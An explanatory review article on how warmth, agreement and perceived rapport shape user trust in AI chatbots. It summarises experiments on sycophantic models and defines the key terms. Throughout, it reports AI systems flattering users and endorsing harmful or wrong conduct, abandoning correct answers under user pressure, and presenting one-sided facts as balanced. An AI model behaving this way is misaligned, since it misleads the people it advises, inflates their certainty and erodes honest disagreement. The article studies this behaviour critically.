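# Perceived rapport and user trust in AI systems

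## Rapport, warmth, agreement and trust: what the terms mean

Perceived rapport is a user's feeling of being understood by an AI system and in tune with it. Researchers study whether that feeling, and the friendly or agreeable wording that tends to produce it, leads people to believe a system more than its accuracy warrants. This has become a practical question because people now take personal problems, as well as factual ones, to chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write their own replies). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

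Studies of rapport and trust in AI systems often seem to contradict each other, in large part because researchers use the same word for different measurements. For example, some experimenters use "trust" to mean a rating of the system's competence, while others use it to mean whether people took the system's advice.

### Four replies to one mistake

Suppose someone with a bad cold tells a chatbot that antibiotics will clear it up, and that they have some left over from last year. The belief is false because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act only on bacteria. The chatbot could reply in any of four ways.

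| | Agrees | Corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Oh no, that sounds miserable. Yes, the antibiotics should clear it up. I hope you feel better soon." | "Oh no, that sounds miserable. Antibiotics won't help with this one, though, because a virus causes it. I hope you feel better soon." |
| Neutral | "Yes. Antibiotics clear up colds." | "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do not affect viruses." |

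The rows differ in warmth, which is how much a system's words lead users to infer friendly and helpful intent. The columns differ in agreement, which means taking the user's side on the question being discussed, whatever the tone. Both corrections are examples of honest disagreement, in which the system tells the user they are wrong when the evidence is against them.

Both agreeing replies, the curt "Yes" as well as the sympathetic one, are sycophancy in the sense of agreement, validation or flattery that the facts or merits do not warrant. In communication research, the term also implies a motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) connects sycophancy to older work on flattery and ingratiation, and lists among its defining features an instrumental orientation, meaning that the flatterer wants to gain something. It is hard to say what a language model wants to gain, so experiments on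 chatbots generally judge only the reply. But a model that was simply mistaken about the medicine would also write "Yes". A tester can separate ignorance from sycophancy by asking the model the same question without the user's opinion and seeing whether the answer changes.

Praise is a favourable judgement of the user, such as "Smart of you to treat it early". It usually makes a reply warmer, but the warm replies in the table contain none, and praise can also accompany a correction. Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, even when no factual claim is involved. In their example, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model replies "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user while contradicting them. Perceived humanness is a separate concept, referring to how human-like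 users judge the system to be. A remark like "I had one just like it in March" would probably raise it, whether the reply is kind or grumpy.

Rapport is not in the table because it is part of the user's experience of the exchange. In *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990) proposed that rapport between people has three components: mutual attentiveness, positivity (friendliness and caring) and coordination (being "in sync"). They held that it exists only in interaction and is not a personality trait. One component can be present without another. Teenage boys in verbal combat attend closely to each other without any friendliness, and old friends in a heated argument may be well coordinated but not at all positive. The weights also shift as people get to know each other. Positivity counts for more at first, when strangers expect politeness and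 forgive awkwardness. Later, people judge rapport more by how smoothly they understand each other, and they feel freer to disagree, so the concept does not require agreement.

Studies of chatbots ask only the user how the conversation felt, so "rapport" here means the user's perception, not a property of the model. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal wrote that someone who displays interest and warmth without feeling either can still make the other person feel rapport.

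### Trust, reliance and belief

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor that party. They distinguished trust from three qualities that make someone seem to deserve it. Ability is skill within some domain. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles the truster finds acceptable.

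Their example of a junior employee choosing a mentor shows how one quality can be high while another is low. The employee may not want to confess mistakes to a brilliant and principled manager who has no attachment to them, because the manager might use the information for the company's benefit. A kind manager who does not know how the company works could wreck the employee's career while trying to help.

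Research on chatbots often divides trust more coarsely. Cheng and colleagues measured performance trust, the belief that the system is capable and reliable, and moral trust, the belief that it has integrity. These correspond to ability and integrity, but neither definition clearly includes benevolence, the quality that a warm reply most directly suggests. A study with only these two measures could miss a change in perceived benevolence.

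Engineers began studying trust through work on autopilots and control rooms. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See reviewed that work and distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Reliance on a chatbot means following its advice in a decision, and overreliance means accepting its answer when it is wrong. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but lack the time to switch it on. In one set of experiments they cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but rejected the automated aids more often.

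Whether more trust is good depends on the system. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system, which steered them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who distrusted good controllers and lost the benefits by refusing to use them. They use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a chatbot moderately on everything, from spelling to drug doses, has poor resolution even if their average level of trust is about right.

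Epistemic influence is the change a system causes in what a user believes or how confidently they believe it. Persuasion is influence towards a position a message argues for. The person with the cold may have been 70 per cent sure about the antibiotics before the chat and 95 per cent sure afterwards. A survey that measured only which side they were on would show no effect.

Rapport, warmth, agreement and trust can vary separately. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 participants replies to an interpersonal dilemma and labelled the same replies as coming from either a human or an AI. The AI label lowered moral trust by about 1.1 points and performance trust by about 0.6 points on seven-point scales, but it did not significantly change how far sycophantic replies convinced participants that they were in the right. People can also cooperate without trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that an employee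 may cooperate with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. They also distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss enough to deliver any.

### The proposed chain

The usual worry about friendly AI systems assumes a sequence of four steps:

1. The system gives a cue, such as sympathy, praise or agreement.
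2. The user feels understood and in tune with it.
3. The user comes to trust it more.
4. The user follows its advice, or changes a belief.

Each link in the chain needs its own evidence. Experimenters can randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral chatbot, so they can show fairly easily that the cue changed how people felt. They cannot randomly assign people to feel rapport, so the link from rapport to trust is harder to establish. If users who report more rapport also report more trust, the rapport may have caused the trust, or a sensible answer may have caused both. Researchers often examine the middle of the chain with mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether an effect runs through an intermediate step. Testing the last link requires measuring what people did or believed, because a trust rating measures only the third step.

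A cue may have little effect on behaviour even if every step between them is real. Suppose that, in a simple linear model, the cue affects reliance only through a chain of three steps, and a change of one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) in each variable changes the next by half a standard deviation. The effect of the cue on reliance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or an eighth of a standard deviation. With effects like these, which are invented for illustration, the same experiment could find an obvious change in how people feel about a chatbot and no detectable change in what they do.

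Agreement may also make people more confident simply because they have heard their own view repeated, without making them trust the system more. The labelling experiment is consistent with this, since lower trust in the AI did not protect participants from its influence.

### Why friendly cues might work

In the stereotype content model of Fiske and colleagues, people judge others mainly on warmth (friendliness and prosocial intent) and competence (capability and efficacy). In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the model to chatbots by prompting one to show three levels of each quality. More warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while more competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed. Both raised trust, but competence raised it much more. People therefore seem to judge a machine's warmth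 and competence separately.

A 1990s research programme called "Computers Are Social Actors" claimed that people judge machines socially. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) summarised its argument that people apply the rules of human interaction to computers even while knowing that computers do not warrant it. In the paper's experiment, 56 students ranked twelve items by usefulness for surviving in a desert, then exchanged views with a computer whose ranking differed from each student's own by a fixed rule. Students who were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer saw it as more similar to themselves, found its information friendlier and better, and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions. Calling the student and computer the "blue team" had no effect alone.

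The computer showed every student identical text, so the difference in perceived friendliness came entirely from what students believed about their relation to it. It also disagreed with every student to the same degree, so a sense of affiliation can increase influence without any agreement. However, being evaluated together may have given the students a practical reason to cooperate, so affiliation may not explain the whole result.

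*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested flattery. A computer tried to guess an animal that the participant had in mind, and the 41 participants received sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback. Those who got insincere praise gave more positive reports than those who got generic feedback. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects, and having pleasant feelings about a guessing game is very different from relying on advice. A companion experiment by the same researchers, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, came closer to measuring behaviour. It found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer.

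People do not treat machines exactly as they treat other people, though. Lee and See describe an experiment in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was a colleague but was really the same controller. How operators thought the other party saw them affected their willingness to delegate to the supposed colleague, but not to the automatic controller.

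Two further explanations apply only to agreement. The first is that people are attracted to others who are similar to them. Lee and See report that software phrasing its advice as "You should definitely do this" tends to appeal to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" suits submissive ones. A shared opinion is a more obvious similarity than a shared manner. The second explanation is psychological reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom of thought or action when someone seems to threaten it. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, argue that a chatbot can feel like such a threat if it keeps presenting the other side, but not if it shifts towards the user's view. In their experiment with 224 people discussing driverless cars, those whose chatbot adapted to their opinion reported less irritation and fault-finding.

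### Why they might backfire

Theory also supports the opposite prediction. Sun and Wang draw on the idea that the effects of friendly cues do not simply add up. Past some threshold, the cues start to look like a strategy, as in a sales pitch, and listeners begin to wonder what the speaker wants. They give little thought to a single cue, but examine agreement more closely when it comes with compliments.

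Research on flattery between people gives this some support. *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese study of how computer messages affect mood and choice, reviews findings that people enjoy flattery even when they know it is false, and that it makes them more open to the flatterer's requests. The review also notes that flattery no longer increases liking or openness when the praise is so blatant that the flatterer's wish to be liked is obvious.

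Sun and Wang found the pattern the threshold idea predicts. When the chatbot praised users heavily, adapting to their opinions made it seem less authentic than staying balanced did, and trust fell along with authenticity. One participant compared the chatbot to a "yes man". When the chatbot was neutral, adapting made it seem more authentic. A man in that group doubted that its agreement came from its programming, saying, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars."

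This suggests that users may not see through sycophancy unaided. They recognized it by the chatbot's style. The neutral chatbot was instructed to abandon its balanced position and did so just as readily, but users took this as a sign of sincerity. In the example of the cold, the flat "Yes" might therefore do more harm than the gushing one.

### When warmth is a reason to trust

Whether warmth should increase trust is a separate question from whether it does, and the answer depends on what warmth is evidence of.

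Between people, warmth can be evidence of goodwill. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times more likely a well-meaning person is to act warmly than an indifferent one. If well-meaning people are warm 80 per cent of the time and indifferent people 40 per cent, a warm greeting should double the odds that a stranger means well. Warmth keeps some value as evidence because it takes effort to sustain and people who fake it tend to slip up. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal thought coordination was especially hard to fake, since it depends on the ability to take the other person's perspective.

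A model can produce the same signals at no cost. A developer can train or instruct it to be warm in every reply, and then the ratio is one and the greeting tells the user nothing. Even coordination becomes cheap. The Psychologist reported an experiment in which 69 students listened, in virtual reality, to a digital agent arguing for a campus security policy. For half of them the agent copied their own head movements after four seconds, and these students found it more likeable and more persuasive. Copying with a delay takes no grasp of anyone's perspective. (The researchers left out eight students who noticed the mimicry, so the result holds only for people who were not suspicious.)

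Friendliness matters most to rapport during a first meeting, but Mayer and colleagues argue that evidence about benevolence builds up only as a relationship continues. New users may therefore feel rapport with an AI system when they know least about whether it serves their interests.

It is still reasonable to give warmth some weight. Lee and See note that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. A company that takes care over how its product treats a distressed user may also take care over its accuracy. But the company also has a commercial reason to make its product pleasant. Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13 per cent more inclined to return to a sycophantic model than to one that disapproved of their conduct, and the definition of benevolence excludes the desire for returning customers as a motive.

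A better argument is that some warmth shows comprehension. "That sounds miserable" would fit almost any complaint, but a reply that addresses the user's particular worry and the medicine they mentioned three messages earlier shows that the system has taken in their situation, which good advice requires. Users seem to respond to this difference. Kadambi and colleagues found that users trusted a chatbot more when it was prompted to infer their state of mind, with no detectable increase when it was prompted to share their feelings. But this kind of warmth is evidence only of the ability to follow what the user wrote, not of medical knowledge.

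For judging a single answer, the argument against relying on warmth looks stronger. The two warm replies about the cold open and close with the same words, and one of them is wrong, so the user has to choose between them by checking the stated reason, in this case whether a virus causes colds. A system's willingness to correct people is also a better sign of honesty than its kindness, at least if it agrees with them when they are right. This assumes that warm and neutral models make mistakes equally often. If making a model warmer also made it less accurate, the ratio would drop below one, and a warm tone would be a reason to trust the answer less.

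## Experiments in which the AI agrees or disagrees with the user

Researchers typically test the effect of agreement by giving some people a chatbot that takes their side and others one that does not, then comparing how the groups rate the chatbot and what they believe afterwards. In most of these experiments, people trusted the agreeable chatbot more, but in one experiment on factual questions, they trusted it much less.

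The most detailed evidence on personal advice comes from Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026). They measured how often 11 models take the user's side, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. They preregistered their analyses for all three.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested the models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 prompts in which someone describes something they have done or might do. Another language model identified the replies that explicitly affirmed the action and those that explicitly did not. The "action endorsement rate" is the share of these replies that affirmed the action, so replies that took no side do not count.

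On 3,027 everyday advice questions, humans endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 per cent higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters the community had voted to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 per cent of these. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the replies that took a side. The median model took a side in only 1,432 replies, so roughly one reply in ten explicitly endorsed a harmful act.

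The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This figure is best read as a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

That zero comes from how the researchers selected the posts. Since the right answer was the same every time, a model that replied at random would also have sided with the author about half the time. The Reddit figure on its own is therefore weak evidence of a bias towards the user. The everyday questions are better evidence, and so is a test from 2026. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini multiple-choice questions along with the user's opinion. With no special instructions, the model chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 72 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the question set.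 An unbiased model would average about 50 per cent.

Meng (2026) questioned the human baseline in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. Highly rated online comments and expert answers, Meng objected, may not represent ordinary social life, in which people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play, such as adviser, editor or neutral outsider. They had used people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers as the baseline. They left open whether friends and relatives would differ more or less from the models. This dispute does not affect the experiments, which compare one AI reply with another.

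### What agreement did to people in a conflict

In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being in one of four dilemmas. The researchers had adapted these from Reddit posts whose writers were blamed by the community but defended by GPT-4o. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or disapproved of it. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

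In study 3, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model in an eight-turn live chat. Some got a model that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do by default, while others got one that disapproved.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the affirming replies, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Study 2a, imagined dilemma (804 people) | Study 2b, imagined dilemma with source label (801) | Study 3, chat about a real conflict (800) |
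|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. In relative terms, Cheng and colleagues report that agreement raised performance trust by 6 to 8 per cent, moral trust by 6 to 9 per cent, rated quality by 9 to 15 per cent and intention to return by 13 per cent. It also raised participants' sense of being in the right by 62, 43 and 25 per cent in the three studies, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 28, 21 and 10 per cent.

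Agreement therefore changed what people thought about the conflict more than what they thought about the AI. In study 2a, the percentages imply that people who read a disapproving reply rated their own conduct at about 3.3, a little below the midpoint of the scale, while those who read an affirming one rated it at about 5.3. So one reply made the difference between feeling somewhat in the wrong and somewhat in the right. If agreement influenced people only by making them trust the AI, its effect on their judgement should usually be smaller than its effect on trust, since effects tend to shrink along a chain. The opposite happened, which suggests that much of the influence did not depend on trust. (The comparison is rough, because a point on one scale need not mean the same as a point on another.)

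Participants also apologised or admitted fault more often after disapproval (75 per cent of messages) than after agreement (50 per cent). One likely reason is that the AI's affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Both analyses were exploratory.

The effects on judgement were smallest in the live chat (study 3), which is the closest of the three to normal use. People know far more about their own quarrels than about a vignette, so a chatbot is probably less able to change their minds. The agreement in study 3 is also harder to call sycophancy. A crowd had already judged the person in the vignettes to be in the wrong, but nobody independently judged the real conflicts, and some participants were presumably in the right.

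### Warm agreement and neutral agreement

Study 2a varied both whether the AI agreed with the user and the style of its replies. Half of the affirming replies and half of the disapproving ones were warm and human-like, with emotion, informality and a sense of personal connection. The rest were neutral and machine-like. These are the same four combinations as in the replies about antibiotics and colds.

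Style did not significantly affect how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, nor did it significantly change the effect of agreement on either. Cheng and colleagues conclude that making a sycophantic model sound less friendly is unlikely to protect its users. They repeated the point in their reply to Meng's letter, and *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes the passage.

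The conclusion seems right for these outcomes, because any effect of style must have been much smaller than the two-point effect of agreement. A modest effect is still possible, since the confidence intervals for agreement extend about a third of a point either side of the estimate, and the interval for an interaction between two factors is always wider. The warm style also combined friendliness with human-likeness, so study 2a cannot separate their effects.

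Style mattered for only one outcome, moral trust. Agreement raised it by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral, but the confidence interval runs from 1.14 points to almost zero, so this difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, people gave a sycophantic AI less credit for integrity when it was also friendly, though they were no less convinced by it.

In study 2b, the AI label lowered trust, quality ratings and willingness to come back, but it did not reduce the reply's influence. Among people who saw the adviser as more objective, agreement raised the sense of being in the right by an extra 0.72 points and lowered willingness to make amends by an extra 0.52. But the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, and some may have called a reply objective because it had already convinced them.

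Participants often described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". Stanford's news service (2026) reports that they rated the sycophantic and the critical AI as equally objective, and that the sycophantic replies tended to use neutral, academic language. Such flattery is easy to miss because a reply can approve of someone's conduct by describing their motives sympathetically, without including the words "you were right". *In defense of social friction* (Perry, 2026), the commentary that *Science* published alongside the study, accepts that sycophantic AI distorts social judgement. Perry also called the flattery "subtle" when interviewed for Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

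### Agreement compared with what?

The main limitation of these experiments is that they have no neutral condition. They compare agreement only with disapproval, so the higher trust after agreement could mean that agreement raised trust, that disapproval lowered it, or both. The effects on judgement have the same problem, because some of the two-point gap in study 2a may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves.

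A neutral condition is hard to build because people often take "neutral" replies as implicit approval, as Cheng and colleagues found. This makes sense when people discuss their own conduct, since someone who confesses to a friend and hears no objection will probably assume there is none. Other researchers have tried two substitutes. One is an AI that presents several perspectives without taking a side, as in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which includes a three-week study. The other is an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions.

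*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or an unmodified popular model. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, while those with the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer messages. The unmodified model had much the same effects as the validating one.

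Naveed and Fain found something similar for trust. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On five-point scales, people gave the objective version 3.73 for trust and the ordinary one 4.26. The objective version also scored lowest for respect and satisfaction. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one on any of the three.

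The versions differed greatly in how well they stood up to pressure. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective version ended with 82 per cent of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one with 9 per cent. Without pressure, all four did about equally well on a general knowledge test. So making the model more willing to correct people cost it half a point of trust, while making it much more sycophantic gained it nothing that the experiment could detect. (With about 50 people per version, it could have missed a gain of a quarter of a point.)

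This suggests that much of the 6 to 9 per cent difference in trust that Cheng and colleagues found may come from users trusting a chatbot less when it disapproves of them, and little from users trusting it more when it agrees more than chatbots already do. Developers could still expect users to trust a chatbot less if they made it more honest, because ordinary chatbots already agree a lot. However, the objective version in Naveed and Fain's experiment may also have sounded colder. They did not vary tone and agreement separately, so people may have disliked the tone of the corrections more than the corrections themselves.

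The version people used had little effect on their opinions. They changed their rating of the policy in about 37 per cent of discussions whichever version they used. Confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 4 per cent with the ordinary one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

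### Political opinions and one-sided facts

Opinions moved more clearly in a larger set of experiments. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 Americans talk briefly to chatbots about divisive political issues. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The first experiment split 1,083 people into four groups. Three discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no instructions. The fourth talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, repeated this for abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

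Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effects. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to use them. After talking to these chatbots, people were also more inclined to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy, although a conversation about gun control gives no evidence for such a rating.

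People viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both kinds were one-sided, so people seem to have judged bias by how far a chatbot's position was from their own. A survey that asks users whether an AI is fair may therefore mostly measure whether it agrees with them.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the user's view, while others validated or disagreed without giving any facts. The facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, and the validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. This bears on the idea that people come to believe a chatbot because they like it, since the validation they enjoyed did little to change their minds.

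True facts can mislead when a chatbot selects them to support one side. Suppose someone is 70 per cent sure that a policy is good, and a chatbot lists three facts in its favour, each twice as likely to turn up if the policy is good as if it is bad. If the person treats them as a fair sample, the odds rise eightfold and confidence rises to 95 per cent. But a chatbot that looks only for favourable facts could probably have found three even if the policy were bad, so someone who knew how it chose them should stay close to 70 per cent. The mistake is to assume that the selection is impartial, and Rathje and colleagues found that people did see these chatbots as unbiased.

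*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports on a task with a right answer, in which people tried to discover a rule. Default chatbots acted much like chatbots set up to confirm the user's guesses, and cut the rate of discovery by a factor of about five. A chatbot can therefore hinder discovery without praising the user or saying anything false.

### When praise makes agreement look suspicious

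In Sun and Wang's experiment on driverless cars, as the previous section described, adapting to people's opinions made a chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised them and more authentic when it did not. Every version of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and began with a balanced overview. These are the mean ratings of authenticity, on a seven-point scale:

| | Adapts to the user's opinion | Keeps giving both sides |
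|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. All four means are close to the midpoint, so no version struck people as clearly sincere or clearly fake. The interaction (that the effect of adapting depends on tone) has a p-value of .033 and explains about 2 per cent of the variation. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors suggests that neither half of the pattern would be significant alone. The drop of 0.48 with praise would have a p-value of about .09, and the rise of 0.38 without it about .19. The data support the conclusion that adapting had a different effect in the two tones, but do not firmly establish that it helped in one or hurt in the other.

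It is also unclear how much more complimentary the praising chatbot seemed than the neutral one. Participants rated how complimentary the chatbot was, and the averages were 4.97 for the praising version and 4.81 for the neutral one. Sun and Wang report this gap of 0.16 as significant, but it would be well within chance given their standard errors, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. In an earlier test with 98 other people, the gap was larger, at 5.22 against 4.52. Either way, people found even the neutral chatbot fairly complimentary, perhaps because agreement feels like a compliment. The neutral version was also more formal, so informality may have caused some of the difference.

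The result for trust is even less direct. Sun and Wang report the interaction for authenticity and infer from a mediation analysis that it carried over to trust. The indirect effect on trust in the chatbot's competence was −0.16 (confidence interval −0.37 to −0.01). But participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, straight after the chat, so someone who disliked the conversation for any reason could have given both low ratings.

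The written comments support the idea that open friendliness makes people somewhat more suspicious of agreement. In the group of around 56 people whose chatbot both praised and adapted, 26 wrote sceptical remarks, and several complained that the chatbot had added nothing to their arguments. Study 2a also found, on a different topic and with a different measure, that agreement gained less moral trust when the style was warm. Both results are fragile, but they point in the same direction, and the idea seems more likely than not to be true.

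It is unclear whether suspicion protects users from being influenced. Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes to driverless cars. The share of people who kept or strengthened their original attitude was 73 per cent with the neutral adapting chatbot, 68 per cent with the praising one, and 57 to 60 per cent with the chatbots that gave both sides. Sun and Wang did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and the figures include people whose attitudes did not change.

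### Agreement about checkable facts

In an older experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found that sycophancy reduced trust. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and the others used a version instructed to enthusiastically affirm whatever the user believed and never correct them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

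With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. The second figure may overstate people's trust, because the sycophantic chatbot repeated their own guesses, so anyone who consulted it and then kept their first answer counted as following it.

Carro also showed half of each group the correct answer after each question, to see whether people objected to the flattery itself or only to wrong answers. Among users of the sycophantic version, rated trust fell significantly when they saw the answers (p = .0016) but not when they did not (p = .26). Their behaviour, however, suggests that people don't need to catch the chatbot in an error to lose trust in it. Of the 29 who relied on the sycophantic chatbot throughout, 16 had not seen the correct answers and 13 had. If each half contained 25 people,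 seeing the answers made little difference to whether people kept using it.

Fifteen of those 16 people also described the chatbot's answers as unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them. They had realized, without an answer key, that a chatbot that confirms every guess is useless for checking guesses, but they kept using it.

The experiment has serious weaknesses. Carro excluded 70 participants (41 per cent), some because they had not followed the instructions and others because their sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. The second reason could apply only to the sycophantic group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Carro also acknowledges that the flattery was extreme, and many participants recognised the behaviour as abnormal. In the sycophantic group, 38 per cent said they would use language models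 in future under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT, so their distrust was partly of the unusual chatbot they had been given.

### Why the results differ

Two differences could explain why agreement raised trust in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and lowered it in Carro's. First, users can look up the month Napoleon died but not who was at fault in a quarrel, so they can go on believing a flattering verdict about a quarrel indefinitely. Second, the flattery from Carro's chatbot was effusive and easy to notice, while the sycophantic replies about conflicts often read like balanced analysis.

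The evidence that visibility matters is somewhat stronger. Sun and Wang varied praise while keeping the topic the same, and found that the effect of agreement depended on the praise. Carro's participants grew suspicious even when they had not seen the correct answers. But visibility seems to affect people's opinion of the AI more than their later beliefs. In study 2a, agreement increased moral trust less when the AI's style was friendlier, but people were just as sure that they had been in the right.

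The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to either explanation. Carro compared sycophancy with a chatbot that was usually correct and had no reason to criticise anyone, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared it with disapproval. Participants also wanted different things. A chatbot that repeats a quiz-taker's guess doesn't help them find the right month. Someone describing a quarrel may want support as well as a verdict, and agreement provides at least the support. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary visible flattery and the chance to check answers within one experiment, and include an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

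Whether users can check an answer depends on their own knowledge as well as on the question. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had novices work on a technical problem with chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were. An expert could have told the better solutions from the worse ones, but the great majority of participants did not notice a difference between the chatbots. Many could still describe sycophancy in chatbots they used in everyday life, because they had seen one contradict itself to keep agreeing with them, which people can notice without knowing the right answer.

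A novice gets no such clue from a first answer. One participant described a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic chatbot, which replied that the real problem was overfitting (when a model learns the quirks of its training data and so does badly on new data). The participant kept believing the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed.

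## Experiments on tone: ratings of trust and humanness

Friendly wording makes a chatbot seem more human but raises trust much less, and in the largest experiment it did not raise trust. These experiments vary how a system talks, regardless of which side it takes. In most, people rate the system after a short conversation, so the experiments mainly test the early steps in the proposed chain, from a cue to a feeling to trust.

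### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

Kadambi and colleagues had 115 people, mostly students (average age 21), chat with Google's Gemini 2.0 in more than 2,000 exchanges. They changed the chatbot's manner through its prompt, the hidden instructions given to a model before the conversation. For 58 people, the prompt set warmth and competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, it did the same with cognitive empathy (working out the user's state of mind) and affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings).

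Two qualities at three levels each made nine combinations. Each person had two exchanges with each combination and then rated it on seven-point scales, with one question per scale (for trust, "To what extent do you trust this AI?"). The table shows how many points the ratings rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Quality set by the prompt | Seems human-like | Trust | Seems to understand the user | Seems competent |
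|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +1.33 | +0.40 |
| Competence | not significant | +2.31 | +1.02 | +2.97 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.31 | +0.80 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | not significant | +0.46 | not significant |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but of the two, only warmth made the chatbot seem more human.

Raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium increased ratings of human-likeness by 1.02 points and trust by 0.54, but raising it from medium to maximal made no significant difference to either. Developers might therefore gain some trust by making a cold chatbot moderately warm, but probably wouldn't gain more by making it warmer than that.

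The gap between the effects of warmth and competence depends on how bad the minimal versions were. Plenty of real software is curt, but no company would release a chatbot that it had told to be incompetent. However, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier work in which warmth influenced trust more than competence did, and the literature review in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls the findings on chatbot warmth mixed. The results may differ because competence has little chance to affect the ratings when every chatbot in an experiment is about equally capable.
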